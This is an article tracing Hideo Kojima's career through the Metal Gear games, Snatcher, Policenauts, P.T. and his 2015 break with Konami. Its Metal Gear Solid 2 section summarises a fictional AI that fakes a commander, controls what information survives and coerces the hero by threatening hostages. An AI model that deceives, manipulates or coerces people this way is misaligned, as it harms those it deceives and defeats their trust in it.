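# Hideo Kojima's career, from Metal Gear at Konami to an independent Kojima Productions

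## Joining Konami and making the first Metal Gear, 1986 to 1994

Hideo Kojima (born 1963) is a Japanese game designer, writer and director, best known for Metal Gear, a series of stealth games in which the player succeeds more by avoiding detection than by fighting. He made the series at the Japanese publisher Konami from 1987 to 2015 and has since run his own studio, Kojima Productions. Critics study his career because they treat him as an auteur, the main author of works that many people made, and because a company funded and owned those works for most of his career.

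### Before Konami

Kojima's parents watched a film with their children every night, and nobody went to bed until it had finished. He wanted to direct films. In high school he made them with a friend's Super 8 camera, and at university, where he studied economics, he wrote fiction, hoping that a prize might lead someone to offer him a film to direct. His father had died when Kojima was in junior high school, and the family could not afford art school, as he told Schilling in *The Fellowship 2020* (2020), an interview for the British film academy BAFTA.

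Two games turned him toward the industry. According to PC Gamer's *Hideo Kojima says Super Mario Bros was the catalyst*, he credits Nintendo's 1985 platform game with bringing him into the business. The other was The Portopia Serial Murder Case, a detective story by Yuji Horii that Kojima played on Nintendo's Famicom console. Time Extension's *The DNA of Hideo Kojima* lists it among the four games that he says affected him most, and he cites its story as the reason. He told Schilling that a different game, the arcade shooter Xevious, showed him that games could build a world as films and novels do. His recollections shift like this from one interview to the next, which matters because they are most of the evidence for these early years.

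Kojima has given two reasons for choosing Konami. One is that it was the only game developer listed on the Japanese stock exchange, which Kronman retells in *Setting Out* as a typical Kojima anecdote. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Nintendo had been listed since the 1960s. In an account quoted by Bounding Into Comics, Kojima gave a more practical reason. A major company had offered him a job in Tokyo, but moving there would have left his mother living alone, so he looked for work in Kansai, the region around Osaka, and Konami had its headquarters in Kobe. He said Konami had never recruited a planner (the Japanese industry's word for a designer) before, and it put him through more than five interviews and an improvised drawing test. Both reasons may have influenced him. He told Schilling that parents at the time wanted their children to work for large firms that were unlikely to collapse,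 and a stock market listing would have helped reassure them.

Kojima joined Konami in 1986 and was placed in the division that made games for MSX, a home computer standard sold mainly in Japan. He was disappointed, because he had hoped to work on the Famicom, which dominated the market, and he found the MSX's sixteen colours too restrictive. His first assignment was a small part in Penguin Adventure. GAMINGbible's *Stealth, Cyberpunk and Seabirds* (2021) notes that his name is missing from the game's credits, which list the designer Ryouhei Shogaki and the co-director Hiroyuki Fukui, and Kojima has claimed only some gimmicks and ideas.

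The first game Kojima could call his own was never released. Konami had cancelled a wrestling game midway, and Kojima, who thought its characters were well drawn, spent a month looking for another use for them. By the time he returned from company training, the project had become a platform game with a heroine, called Lost Warld, a blend of "war" and "world". He wrote 200 to 300 pages of script and ideas for it. Konami then decided it was too ambitious for the MSX and cancelled it. Kojima said in one account that the work had lasted three months, and in another that it had lasted half a year. In an interview that Time Extension quotes, he later called the cancellation "the biggest disappointment of my life".

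### A combat game the machine could not run

Metal Gear began as someone else's project, and it was failing. Several Konami veterans had spent two years repeatedly building and scrapping a war game for the MSX2, the second version of the MSX standard. Kojima said in 1999 that, according to office legend, anyone who got involved ended up demoted. Nobody has ever said publicly who started the project.

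Kojima explained the problem at the Game Developers Conference in March 2009. His bosses wanted a home version of the arcade combat games then in fashion, which according to The Escapist's live notes meant a background, a player, more than four enemies, and bullets. The MSX2 drew moving objects as sprites, small images that the hardware lays over the background, and could show only eight of them on the same horizontal line. The Register (2009) reported from the talk that giving a character a second colour meant placing a second sprite on top of the first, so a two-colour soldier used two of the eight. A player and four enemies standing level would need ten, without counting bullets, and the machine does not display any sprite after the eighth. According to Gear Live's *GDC 09 Hideo Kojima Solid Game Design Making the Impossible Possible*, Kojima's practical limit was a player, two enemies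 and two bullets.

So he looked for a way to make a war game with few enemies and little shooting. His first idea came from The Great Escape, the 1963 film about prisoners of war who resist by escaping. He doubted that players would pay to run away. Hiding had the same problem, and The Game Reviews' *GDC 09* quotes him calling it "not very heroic". James Bond gave him the answer, because a lone agent who breaks into enemy territory also avoids fights but looks brave doing it.

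Kojima has given a second motive, unrelated to the hardware's sprite limits. He told Schilling that he was against making a Rambo-style game because both his parents had lived through the war and he had grown up on their stories of air raids. Only his word supports this moral objection, while other evidence also supports the hardware limits. The two motives are compatible, and he gave both in PlayStation Blog's *Hideo Kojima Reflects on 25 Years of Metal Gear*.

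His colleagues were unimpressed. He was a new planner who had never finished a game, and they told him that no such games existed. Time Extension's *I Almost Quit Konami In The '80s, Says Hideo Kojima* (2024) quotes him describing "passive-aggressive resistance" so bad that he was ready to leave the company. (But he told PlayStation Blog that he had considered leaving earlier, after Lost Warld was cancelled.) An older employee then called a meeting and presented the idea for him, which made the team more receptive. Gerblick's *Nobody at Konami believed in Metal Gear until Hideo Kojima showed them* reports that they were finally convinced by a working build in which an exclamation mark popped up over a startled guard.

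### How detection works

Konami released Metal Gear for the MSX2 in July 1987. The player controls Solid Snake, a special forces recruit sent alone into the fortified state of Outer Heaven to destroy Metal Gear, a walking tank that can launch nuclear missiles. The game shows one fixed screen at a time from overhead, and the next screen appears when Snake walks off the edge.

Guards walk set routes. Each one sees only in a straight line ahead, in one of four directions, so Snake is safe a little to either side of that line. The player watches the route, waits for the guard to turn, and moves. If Snake crosses the line, the exclamation mark appears and the game switches to an alert, in which guards run at him and shoot. What happens next depends on how he gave himself away:

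- A guard who spots Snake usually shows one exclamation mark. Only the enemies already on that screen attack, and Snake can escape by walking to the next screen.
- A camera, a sensor or the noise of an unsuppressed gun produces two marks. Reinforcements then arrive from off-screen, and the alert ends only if Snake kills them all, gets outdoors, enters a lift or reaches a boss fight.

Firing a gun is therefore one of the worst ways to deal with a guard, and Snake starts the game unarmed. Punching a guard from behind is quiet and sometimes yields food or ammunition. Kojima compared the alert to Pac-Man, with the guards as the ghosts.

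The game's other systems give the player reasons to keep sneaking. Key cards open particular doors. Every five rescued hostages raise Snake's rank, which lets him carry more and survive longer, and killing one lowers it. A radio connects him to his commander, Big Boss, and to members of the local resistance. Kojima valued the radio because it let events unfold elsewhere, among other characters, while the player stayed in control of Snake. He also used it to trick the player. Late in the game, Big Boss, who turns out to be the leader of Outer Heaven, starts giving advice that leads Snake into traps, and he finally orders the player to switch the machine off.

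Metal Gear sold well for its platform, peaking at third in MSX Magazine's Japanese chart, but Kojima told Schilling that the market was extremely small and that the general public had never heard of the game. Most players outside Japan knew a different version. Another Konami division, in Tokyo, converted the game for the Famicom and its Western model, the NES, without the original team's consent. Masahiro Ueno, one of the conversion's programmers, recalled a three-month deadline and an order to make the result as different as possible. In this version, the player destroys a computer instead of the walking tank. Kojima told his 2009 audience that it was "a crap game because I didn't participate on it", but it sold a million copies in the United States.

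### Did Metal Gear found the genre?

The stealth genre probably predates Metal Gear, although The Register's report of the talk ends the story of the sprites with the genre's birth. Time Extension traces the genre to Manbiki Shounen ("Shoplifting Boy", 1979), in which a boy steals from a shop while the owner is looking elsewhere. Silas Warner's Castle Wolfenstein (1981), an American computer game, is very close to the escape game that Kojima's colleagues said did not exist. In it, a prisoner breaks out of a Nazi castle and can put on a stolen uniform to pass the guards.

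Time Extension judges that Metal Gear was an evolution that standardised various elements, which seems about right. Patrol routes, limited sight, a visible alarm and fixed rules for ending it all became ordinary parts of later stealth games. Clint Hocking, a designer on the stealth series Splinter Cell, goes further, saying that without Metal Gear there would be no stealth games. That claim about influence is easier to defend than a claim that Metal Gear was the first stealth game. The term "stealth" came later. Kojima promoted his games as "tactical espionage action", and he told Schilling that "stealth" came from the market and was the better term.

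### Metal Gear 2: Solid Snake

Konami owned Metal Gear and could continue it without Kojima. After the NES version succeeded, the company assigned another team to make Snake's Revenge, a sequel for Western players. Kojima had no plans for his own sequel until he rode a train in Tokyo with a colleague from that team. According to the account quoted by Time Extension, the colleague admitted that this was not the authentic Snake and asked Kojima to make a new game himself. Kojima had a premise by the end of the ride. His superiors hesitated because the Famicom version had sold poorly in Japan, but he persuaded them. He has spoken more favorably of Snake's Revenge than of the NES version of Metal Gear, calling it faithful to the concept and saying he enjoyed it.

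Metal Gear 2: Solid Snake came out for the MSX2 in July 1990 and closed loopholes in the first game's stealth. Guards now see in a 45-degree cone and can turn their heads, so the player can no longer hide by standing just beside their line of sight. A gunshot, a punch against a wall or footsteps on a noisy floor will bring a guard over to investigate, and the player can knock on a wall to lure one away from a door. Guards walk from screen to screen, so leaving the screen is not enough to shake them off. Once they lose track of Snake, the alert lasts until a counter runs down.

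In exchange, Snake can crawl, which muffles his steps and lets him hide under desks and in air ducts. He also has a radar that shows guards on the eight surrounding screens but cuts out during an alert. At one point the player needs a radio frequency that Konami had printed on the back of the game's box. Few people outside Japan saw the game, because Konami had stopped selling MSX games in Europe and the first official English version didn't appear until 2006.

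### Snatcher, Policenauts and the scripting tool

Between the first two Metal Gear games, Kojima wrote and designed Snatcher (1988), a detective adventure for the PC-8801 and MSX2 computers. The player chooses commands such as "look" and "investigate" from a text menu beneath mostly still pictures, and occasionally shoots at targets on a grid. Gillian Seed, an investigator with no memory of his past, hunts robots that kill people and take their places. The game borrows so obviously from Ridley Scott's Blade Runner that it comes close to copyright infringement, and it also takes a good deal from The Terminator and Akira. Kojima and the character designer Tomiharu Kinoshita worked on it as if they were making a film.

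The method made development take two or three times as long as usual, and the strain gave Kojima an ulcer, according to Automaton's *Hideo Kojima discusses the game that gave him an ulcer*. He had planned five or six chapters (accounts differ), but the computers didn't have enough memory for them and the team had overrun its schedule, so Konami released only two, ending on a cliffhanger. A CD version for the PC Engine console added a third in 1992. Konami also rejected his idea of printing a murder victim's last message on the floppy disk in heat-sensitive paint, so that the warmth of the drive would reveal it.

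An English version for the Sega CD console reached Europe in December 1994 and North America a month later. Kojima had no part in it, and it sold only a few thousand copies. scrmbl attributes the low sales to the game's late release and the console's small market share.

Kojima gained more control over his work through these adventure games. On Metal Gear, he had to describe each thing he wanted to the programmers, who made the final decisions. This bothered him a lot, he told PlayStation Blog, so he asked for a script system. Such a system lets the designer write a list of instructions (show this picture, start this music, play this animation) that the program carries out in order, so he can change the timing of a scene without asking anyone to rewrite code. Kojima connects the tool with the origin of Snatcher, but other accounts date it to after Metal Gear 2, which would make it a tool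 for his next adventure game, Policenauts.

Of these games, Policenauts took the longest to complete. Kojima had finished the planning, story and storyboard in 1990, according to Time Extension's *Hideo Kojima Reflects On The Policenauts Sequel That Never Happened* (2023), but production was delayed, and Konami released the game only in July 1994, for the PC-9821 computer. Its hero is an astronaut and policeman who drifts in space for 24 years after an accident, then returns as a private detective to the colony where he once served. The two leads look a lot like the partners in Lethal Weapon. Japanese critics praised the animation and voice acting. Konami never released the game abroad, according to PC Gamer's *Hideo Kojima had an idea for a Policenauts sequel*. When the American magazine DieHard GameFan ran spreads on the PlayStation versions of Policenauts and Snatcher in 1996, it did not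 name Kojima.

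## Metal Gear Solid and the studio inside Konami, 1994 to 2013

Kojima started planning a third Metal Gear game in 1994, while he was still working on Policenauts. He intended it for the 3DO, a console that played games from CDs. A preview disc for the 3DO version of Policenauts included Yoji Shinkawa's early character drawings for the new game. In January 1995 the Great Hanshin earthquake badly damaged the studio and halted the work. When the team resumed, it moved the game to Sony's PlayStation.

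Kojima called the game Metal Gear Solid instead of Metal Gear 3 because he thought too few people knew the two MSX2 games. "Solid" came from Snake's codename and also referred to the change from 2D to 3D graphics.

### Stealth in three dimensions

The change required a new game engine, the software that handles graphics, movement and sound. At first one programmer worked on the code, and the team did not reach its full size of about twenty until after September 1996. Kojima liked a small group because he knew what everyone was doing and could tell if someone was ill or unhappy. He planned rooms with Lego bricks and toy figures to see what a camera would show from each position.

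In the story, Snake comes out of retirement to enter a nuclear weapons disposal facility in Alaska. His old unit, FOXHOUND, has taken hostages there and is threatening to launch a missile from a new Metal Gear. The stealth rules come mostly from Metal Gear 2, but the radar now also shows which way each guard is looking. The team found first-person games hard to control, so it kept the overhead view for most of the game. The camera now swings round to show the corridor beyond the corner when Snake presses his back to a wall, and the player sees through his eyes when he crawls into a duct.

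A movable camera also let Kojima direct scenes. Many games of the period told their stories in cutscenes (animated scenes in which the player has little or no control) that were made in advance on powerful computers and stored on the disc as video. These looked much better than the playable parts, so the switch from one to the other was obvious. In Metal Gear Solid, the PlayStation draws the cutscenes live, using the same figures and rooms as the rest of the game. If Snake is wearing the tuxedo, which he gets on every third playthrough of the American version, he wears it in the cutscenes too. The figures were crude, with faces that barely moved. An artist with a background in anime animated them by hand because the team wanted the action to look like a stylised film.

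Voice acting made up for the stiff faces. Much of the dialogue takes place over the Codec, a radio that fills the screen with portraits of the two speakers. It carries the story, as the radio did in the first Metal Gear, and replaces much of the manual. Snake's support team explains which buttons to press and scolds players who rarely save their progress. One ally's frequency appears only on the back of the game's packaging, a trick Kojima had used in Metal Gear 2.

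### The Psycho Mantis fight

Kojima took this mixing of story and machine furthest in the fight with Psycho Mantis, a psychic member of FOXHOUND. Before the fight, Mantis offers to read the player's mind. The program then checks the PlayStation's memory card, which stores saved games, and if it finds saves from certain games, Mantis remarks on the player's taste. He then tells the player to put the controller on the floor, and the program turns on the controller's vibration motor so that Mantis appears to move it with his mind.

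In the fight, Mantis seems to know every move in advance and dodges whatever the player does through the first of the console's two controller ports. The solution is to move the controller to the second port, after which he can no longer anticipate the player and the shots hit him. Players who don't work this out can get the answer from Snake's commander over the radio.

The scene depended on the hardware and on which games people owned, so Konami had to keep changing it. In Japan, if a player's memory card held saves from both Snatcher and Policenauts, Kojima's voice thanked the player for supporting his work. Konami hadn't released the PlayStation versions of those games abroad, so it cut the message from the Western editions. The 2000 Windows edition dropped the mind-reading, and players beat Mantis by switching to the keyboard. For a 2023 re-release, Konami let players create a virtual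 memory card and fill it with saves for Mantis to find.

### Sales and reviews

Konami released Metal Gear Solid in Japan on 3 September 1998, in North America that October and in Europe in February 1999. It sold 1.06 million copies in the United States by the end of 1998, six million worldwide by early 2001, and more than seven million by 2009. Its average on Metacritic, a site that combines review scores, is 94 out of 100, and the Japanese magazine Famitsu gave it 37 out of 40. GameSpot was less enthusiastic in 1998, giving it 8.5 out of 10. It called the game "more of a work of art than ... an actual game" and found it short and the guards too easy to avoid.

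Kojima said in 2014 that nobody, including him, had expected the game to sell. That is hard to reconcile with the $8 million spent on promoting it and the estimated 12 million demo copies distributed in 1998. An excited reaction at E3, the American trade fair, had also raised his hopes for the American market in 1997. His remark may have referred to the start of the project.

Metal Gear Solid's success helped make stealth a familiar kind of game. So did Tenchu, a Japanese game about ninjas, and Thief, an American game about a burglar, which came out the same year.

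### Metal Gear Solid 2 and the missing hero

Konami first showed the sequel at E3 in May 2000, and many commentators took the footage as a sign of what Sony's new PlayStation 2 could do. Players first tried part of it in early 2001, on a demo disc packaged with Zone of the Enders, a robot combat game that Kojima produced and Noriaki Okamura directed. The finished game went on sale in North America on 13 November 2001.

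Metal Gear Solid 2 greatly improved the stealth. Guards work in squads and call for help by radio, which the player can shoot to stop them. Snake can aim in first person, hide in lockers, hang from railings and hold up a guard from behind. With tranquilliser darts and stun grenades, a player can finish the game without deliberately killing anyone.

The trailers had shown Snake throughout, but in the game he is the playable hero only for a prologue aboard a tanker. The player then controls Raiden, a fair-haired novice, for the rest of the game. Konami had even made trailers in which Snake fought Raiden's battles. Kojima said he made the switch because he wanted players to see Snake through someone else's eyes, and because he thought it absurd for a veteran of three missions to need lessons in handling a weapon. Testers of the previous game had also complained about always playing rugged, older-looking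 men.

The deception was part of Kojima's plan to leave players unable to tell fact from fiction. In a design document he finished in January 1999, he wanted "a series of betrayals and sudden reversals" to have this effect. Raiden's mission, to rescue the American president from an offshore plant, closely resembles Snake's in Alaska. Late in the game, Raiden learns that the Patriots, a secret group that runs the United States, have restaged the earlier events, and that the commander who has guided him by radio is a product of their artificial intelligence system, GW. After a virus damages GW, the commander starts to talk nonsense and tells the player to turn off the console, as Big Boss did in 1987. A false game-over screen appears while the fight continues in a small window.

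In the last conversation, an AI tells Raiden that the restaging tested a method for controlling human thought, called the Selection for Societal Sanity. The AI argues that digital society preserves every rumour and triviality, that people retreat into small groups with their own convenient truths, and that someone must therefore decide which information survives. It then orders Raiden to kill the terrorists' leader, and he has to obey because it threatens his girlfriend and a hostage child. Matthew Weise of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later read this as an argument about games, because Raiden, like the player, can do only what someone else has arranged for him. The closing scene supports that reading, as Raiden finds he is wearing dog tags with the name the player typed in earlier and throws them away.

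Critics scored the game even higher than its predecessor, with a Metacritic average of 96, and it had sold about seven million copies by 2004. But some reviewers called the plot incomprehensible and said that the long conversations interrupted play, and many fans resented losing Snake. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the team removed part of the ending, in which a huge vessel pushes the Statue of Liberty aside and crashes through Manhattan, so the released version jumps to the aftermath.

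### Did it predict social media?

The ending's reputation improved in the 2010s. Writers compared it to Facebook's news feed, the 2016 American election and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. Kojima now shares this view. In October 2026, Gizmodo Japan published his conversation with the film director Alejandro G. Iñárritu, whose satire *Digger* deals with misinformation and climate catastrophe. Kojima described his 2001 story as "one where social media took on a life of its own" (translated in Haddick, 2026, *Kojima Explains What The Most Divisive Movie Of 2026 Has In Common*) and said that this world had now become real (Toy People, *Hideo Kojima Says the World of "Metal Gear Solid 2" Has "Become Reality"*).

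The game anticipated some things well. Its AI describes trivial information piling up forever, and groups so separate that their "truths neither clash nor mesh", which is close to what people now call an echo chamber. But people were already worried about this. In the same year, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published Republic.com, about citizens who see only the news they have chosen.

Social media plays no part in the plot of Metal Gear Solid 2. The threat is the Patriots, a hidden political power that wants to filter out what it considers junk. The platforms that now do the filtering are mostly businesses, and they rank posts by what holds people's attention, which often spreads the junk further. Kojima's present fear fits these businesses better than it fits the Patriots. Haddick reports that he told Iñárritu AI was becoming "almost like a concierge", which might leave people meeting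 only those who agree with them. According to Toy People, the two also discussed their scripts as pushing existing trends further rather than predicting the future, and that seems the fairer description of Metal Gear Solid 2.

### Three more games and several farewells

Metal Gear Solid 3: Snake Eater (2004) is set in a Soviet jungle in 1964. Its hero is the young Big Boss, the villain of the MSX2 games, whose superiors order him to kill his mentor. The player has no modern radar and depends on camouflage, with a percentage on the screen showing how well his clothing and face paint match his surroundings. He also has to hunt for food and treat his wounds. At the end, the scene stops until the player shoots the mentor. The game was less popular in the United States than its predecessor. Ryan Payton, an American assistant producer on the series, blamed a crowded Christmas season and an opening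 that took three or four hours to reach "the real meat of the game" (Nutt, 2007, *Infiltrating Kojima Productions*). He didn't mention Raiden, but he was promoting the next game and had little reason to.

By then Kojima was already trying to leave the series. He announced that someone else would direct Metal Gear Solid 4: Guns of the Patriots (2008), and his colleague Shuyo Murata was to take over, but fans protested and Kojima returned to co-direct it with Murata. The PlayStation 3 game is set in a world of private armies and follows a rapidly ageing Snake, who wears a suit that copies the surface he leans against. Payton told Nutt that he had left an Xbox 360 with Western games in a busy part of the studio, and that his colleagues took to the American shooter Gears of War. Metal Gear Solid 4 has a similar camera behind the hero's shoulder, and players can finally move while aiming. The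 story followed the news so closely that, days before the script was due, Kojima asked for a reference to something he had seen on television.

Konami billed Metal Gear Solid 4 as the last Metal Gear that Kojima would direct, but Nutt (2008) pointed out that this claim had been made before. Some evidence suggests that the earlier claims were sincere. Payton said in Engadget's *MGS4's Ryan Payton talks plot fudging and execution essays* (2008) that Kojima's team had written the second and third games "without any backup measures" for a continuation. For example, Metal Gear Solid 2 ends with the discovery that the twelve leaders of the Patriots have been dead for about a century, and the team had to explain this in the fourth game.

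Two years later he directed another, Metal Gear Solid: Peace Walker (2010), for Sony's PlayStation Portable. In it, Big Boss builds a private army in Central America in 1974. The missions are short enough for a handheld, and friends can play many of them together. The player captures enemy soldiers by attaching balloons to them, then puts them to work at an offshore base, where they develop new equipment.

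MCV's *new place for hideo* suggests that fan pressure, or possibly his own need for control, kept bringing him back to the series. Kojima replied that Konami ran the business side and wanted more of a successful series. "Maybe if I quit Konami that pressure might be a bit better," he said.

### Kojima Productions, 2005 to 2013

Konami had given Kojima his own studio before Metal Gear Solid 4. For about ten years, his team had belonged to a Konami subsidiary, where he spent half his time on management. Konami merged its group companies on 1 April 2005 and turned the team into Kojima Productions, a wholly owned studio, according to *Konami Forms Kojima Productions Development Studio* (Carless, 2005). A Konami executive said the purpose was "to further promote his creativity". Kojima later founded an independent company with the same name.

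Kojima welcomed the arrangement. In GameSpot's *Hideo Kojima Exclusive Q&A*, he said that the parent company would now supply staff and money, so he could concentrate on making games. He wanted people to recognise the studio's name as a guarantee of quality, as they did Pixar's. He also wanted to make an original game once Metal Gear Solid 4 was under way. He didn't discuss the drawback that a studio dependent on Konami's budget also had to meet Konami's demand for sequels.

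Kojima also produced other games. The oddest was Boktai (2003), a vampire-hunting game for Nintendo's Game Boy Advance. Its cartridge has a light sensor and, according to GameSpot's *Hideo Kojima Q&A*, the player needs actual sunlight to play. Like the Mantis fight, it uses something outside the screen as part of the game. But Metal Gear took up more and more of the studio. More than 100 people had worked on Metal Gear Solid 2, and by October 2007 Payton counted over 200 in the group. He told Nutt that the studio had reached that size by moving the teams behind two handheld games onto Metal Gear.

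After Metal Gear Solid 4, the studio began building the Fox Engine so that it could make large games for several consoles with one set of tools. Kojima showed the engine in June 2011. The first game to use it was Pro Evolution Soccer 2014, a football game that another Konami team released in 2013. Konami promoted Kojima in 2011 to executive vice president of Konami Digital Entertainment, its games subsidiary, six years after he had said he was glad to leave management behind. Kojima Productions opened a branch in Los Angeles in 2013.

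### Whose games were they?

Critics reasonably treat Kojima as the series' author, because he wrote, designed and directed each main game, sometimes with a partner, and usually produced it too. He received lifetime achievement awards at the MTV Game Awards in Germany in 2008 and at the Game Developers Conference in 2009, when he was 45.

The credits also show that Kojima shared much of the work. Shinkawa designed the characters and machines from Kojima's concepts, often building a plastic model before he drew the final version, and the look of the series is largely his. Snake's face was younger in the 1998 game because Konami thought a middle-aged hero wouldn't sell. Tomokazu Fukushima co-wrote the first three Metal Gear Solid games, and Murata co-wrote the fourth. Some fans think the writing declined after Fukushima left, and they could be right, but the credits don't separate his lines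 from Kojima's. The best independent evidence of Fukushima's ability is a Metal Gear game for the Game Boy Color from 2000, which he wrote and Shinta Nojiri directed, with Kojima only producing. Reviewers praised it highly.

Kojima's control is easiest to see in the cutscenes, which are also his critics' main complaint. The ending of Metal Gear Solid 4 runs for more than an hour. His colleague Payton told Nutt that Kojima understood the criticism and had originally planned shorter scenes, but the story kept growing because it had to conclude Snake's story. A publisher or co-writer with more power over the script might have made him cut it.

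The size of the studio limited Kojima more than his collaborators did. With twenty people, he could follow everyone's work and adjust it as they went. He later said this became too difficult once the team had passed 200. "It was impossible to be together and polish everything," he said in CinemaBlend's *Kojima Wants To Keep His New Studio Small*.

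## Leaving Konami and founding an independent studio, 2014 to 2016

In August 2014 Kojima Productions released P.T., a free horror game for the PlayStation 4, under the name of a fictitious company, 7780s Studio. The title stood for "playable teaser", and players who finished the game saw a trailer for Silent Hills, a new entry in a Konami horror series that other teams had made until then. Kojima was planning it with the film director Guillermo del Toro, and the actor Norman Reedus was to play the hero. According to Kojima, Konami's president had called him in 2012, after he mentioned the series in interviews, and asked him to make the next game.

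Kojima had used a fake studio before. In December 2012 he presented a trailer for the next Metal Gear game as the work of "Moby Dick Studio", supposedly a Swedish company led by Joakim Mogren, whose first name is an anagram of Kojima. He said he had wanted to see how people reacted to the Fox Engine when they didn't know it was his.

### P.T. and Silent Hills

P.T. takes place almost entirely in an L-shaped corridor in a suburban house, where the player can only walk and zoom in. The door at the far end leads back to the start of the corridor, which changes each time. A radio reports that a father has murdered his family. Later a refrigerator hangs from the ceiling, leaking blood. The player has to work out what will trigger the next change, with almost no instructions. If the ghost, Lisa, catches the hero, the current loop restarts. Someone who later hacked the camera found that Lisa stays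 directly behind the hero from the moment he picks up a torch, which explains the shadows and noises players had noticed. Near the end, the game shows a false crash message, much like the false game-over screen in Metal Gear Solid 2.

Kojima expected the puzzles to hold players up for at least a week, but some finished within hours. Reverse Shot's *Life Cut Short* explains that not every player had all the clues to the last puzzle, so they had to pool them, and that someone first solved it by accident on a live stream. Sony counted more than a million downloads by the start of September. Several critics listed the free teaser among the year's best games, although some found the last puzzle more frustrating than frightening.

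Konami confirmed on 27 April 2015 that it had cancelled Silent Hills. It took P.T. off the PlayStation store that week and later blocked people who had deleted the game from reinstalling it. By March 2016, more than 194,000 people had signed a petition to continue the project. P.T. is a poor guide to what Silent Hills would have been, because Kojima had said that it was not a demo and had no direct connection to the story of Silent Hills.

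### Metal Gear Solid V

Konami released Kojima's last Metal Gear game as director in two parts. Ground Zeroes, a short prologue set in a single military camp, came out in March 2014. The Phantom Pain followed on 1 September 2015. It is set in 1984, in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan and on the border of Angola and Zaire. Its hero, a mercenary leader, wakes from a nine-year coma and goes after the people who destroyed his army.

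Kojima said that earlier Metal Gear games had put the player "on one rail" from one point to the next. The Phantom Pain has an open world, a large continuous landscape that the player can cross in any direction, on foot, on horseback or by vehicle. Each mission has a target, and the player chooses how to approach it. The player can watch a camp through binoculars, wait for the guards to change at night, use a sandstorm as cover, or move in the rain, which masks footsteps. The guards also adapt, so if the player keeps shooting them in the head, they start wearing helmets. The balloons from Peace Walker return, and the player can now walk around the base that the captured soldiers run.

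Critics praised this freedom highly. The Xbox One version averages 95 on Metacritic, and Famitsu gave the game a perfect 40. Kojima had also cut down the cutscenes, which he now considered outdated, and put much of the story on cassette tapes that players can listen to while doing other things. Some reviewers welcomed the change, while others said that people who skipped the tapes would miss parts of the plot.

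There is good evidence for the complaint that the story of Metal Gear Solid V was unfinished. In the second half, players have to repeat earlier missions at a higher difficulty to reach the ending. A boy called Eli steals the game's giant robot, and the plot never returns to him. The collector's edition includes a video of Episode 51, a mission that would have resolved this, with unfinished scenes and concept drawings. People who searched the PC version's files also found traces of a further chapter. Konami replied in 2016 that it had dropped Episode 51 early in development and had never meant it as the ending. The video doesn't prove that Konami forced Kojima to stop, as many critics assumed, because teams cut material from most large games. After leaving, Kojima told IGN that his next project would be "a complete game", which some readers took as a comment on Metal Gear Solid V.

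The last twist is that the hero is a medic whom surgeons and hypnotists have turned into Big Boss's double. He later becomes the villain whom Solid Snake defeats in the 1987 game.

Quiet, a mute sniper who fights beside the hero in a bikini top and torn tights, drew the sharpest criticism. When Kojima showed her in 2013, David Ellis, who worked on the Halo series, objected that the design confirmed the industry's reputation for immaturity. Kojima answered that he meant her as the opposite of scantily dressed women in other games, and that her critics would be ashamed once they learned the secret reason for her clothes. The reason is that parasites have altered her body and she breathes through her skin. This explanation did not settle the argument, since Kojima and his co-writers had invented the parasites. Polygon's reviewer also noted that the camera lingers on other women in the game,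 for whom the story gives no such reason. Several of the same critics thought Quiet was the most interesting character in the game.

### What The Phantom Pain cost

The usual figure for the game's cost is $80 million. It comes from the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, which reported that spending had passed 10 billion yen, a little over $80 million at 2015 exchange rates. Fortune (2015) dates the figure to April, five months before release, so the final cost was probably higher. GamesIndustry.biz's *Inside Konami* called the game "hugely over budget" but didn't give the budget.

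The Phantom Pain made $179 million in sales on its first day, and Konami had shipped six million copies by December. Shops and platform holders kept part of that money, and Konami also had to pay for marketing, but the game probably still earned back its development costs.

### The break, March to December 2015

Konami announced on 16 March 2015 that it was moving to a "headquarters-controlled system" of production to respond to rapid changes in the market. At about the same time, its websites, social media and job listings stopped mentioning Kojima or his studio, according to *Hideo Kojima Allegedly Leaving Konami After Metal Gear Solid V Release* (Loveridge, 2015). Anime News Network (2015) reported that Konami also dropped him from its list of executives and removed the words "A Hideo Kojima Game" from its Metal Gear Solid page.

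GameSpot's *Kojima Expected to Leave Konami After MGS5, Inside Source Confirms* reported the first explanation, from an anonymous Konami employee. The employee said that after a power struggle, Konami had put Kojima and other senior staff on contracts and restricted their internet access, emails and phone calls. The studio's leaders would leave when the contracts ended in December. Konami would not discuss the details, but said that the company, "including Mr. Kojima", would continue to develop Metal Gear products. Kojima said he was still "100 percent involved" in finishing the game, which was compatible with the employee's account.

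In July, fans noticed that the game's cover no longer carried his name, though the game still credits him in each mission. In August, Nikkei published a report on Konami based on unnamed sources. According to Kotaku's English summary, Kojima Productions had become the "Number 8 Production Department", and its computers could send only internal messages. Nikkei's sources also said that cameras tracked employees' movements, that Konami named staff who took too long over lunch, and that it sent developers it no longer valued to work as security guards or cleaners.

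The New Yorker reported in October that Kojima had left Konami on the 9th. Metal Gear Informer's *According to the New Yorker, Kojima left Konami on October 9th* quotes one of about a hundred guests at a farewell party in the studio, who told the magazine's reporter, Simon Parkin, that it had been "a rather cheerful but also emotional goodbye". The guest had not seen Konami's president or chief executive there. Konami denied that Kojima had left. Its spokesperson said he was still listed as an employee and that he and his team were "taking a long time off from work", as GamesIndustry.biz's *Hideo Kojima gone from Konami* reports. The spokesperson also said the company wasn't sure what the party had been. Parkin posted a photograph of it.

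Both sides may have been technically right, because Kojima could have finished work in October and remained a Konami employee until December. Gematsu's *Hideo Kojima left Konami on October 9* (2015) notes that a clause barring him from competing with Konami ran until then.

On 3 December, The Phantom Pain won two prizes at The Game Awards in Los Angeles, and Kiefer Sutherland, who plays Snake, collected one in Kojima's place. The host, Geoff Keighley, told the audience that a Konami lawyer had informed Kojima he could not attend. The crowd booed, and Konami did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Keighley gave this account under his own name, which makes it stronger than most of that year's reports, but he was hardly neutral because he had helped Kojima plan the Moby Dick Studio hoax. Kojima confirmed his departure less than two weeks after the ceremony.

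### Why it happened

Neither Kojima nor Konami has given a full account of their split. Kojima declined to discuss it with The New Yorker in 2015 because of a legal agreement, and TweakTown's *Hideo Kojima 'contractually forbidden' to discuss Konami breakup* reports that the agreement still bound him after he set up his own company. Outsiders have therefore had to choose among three explanations.

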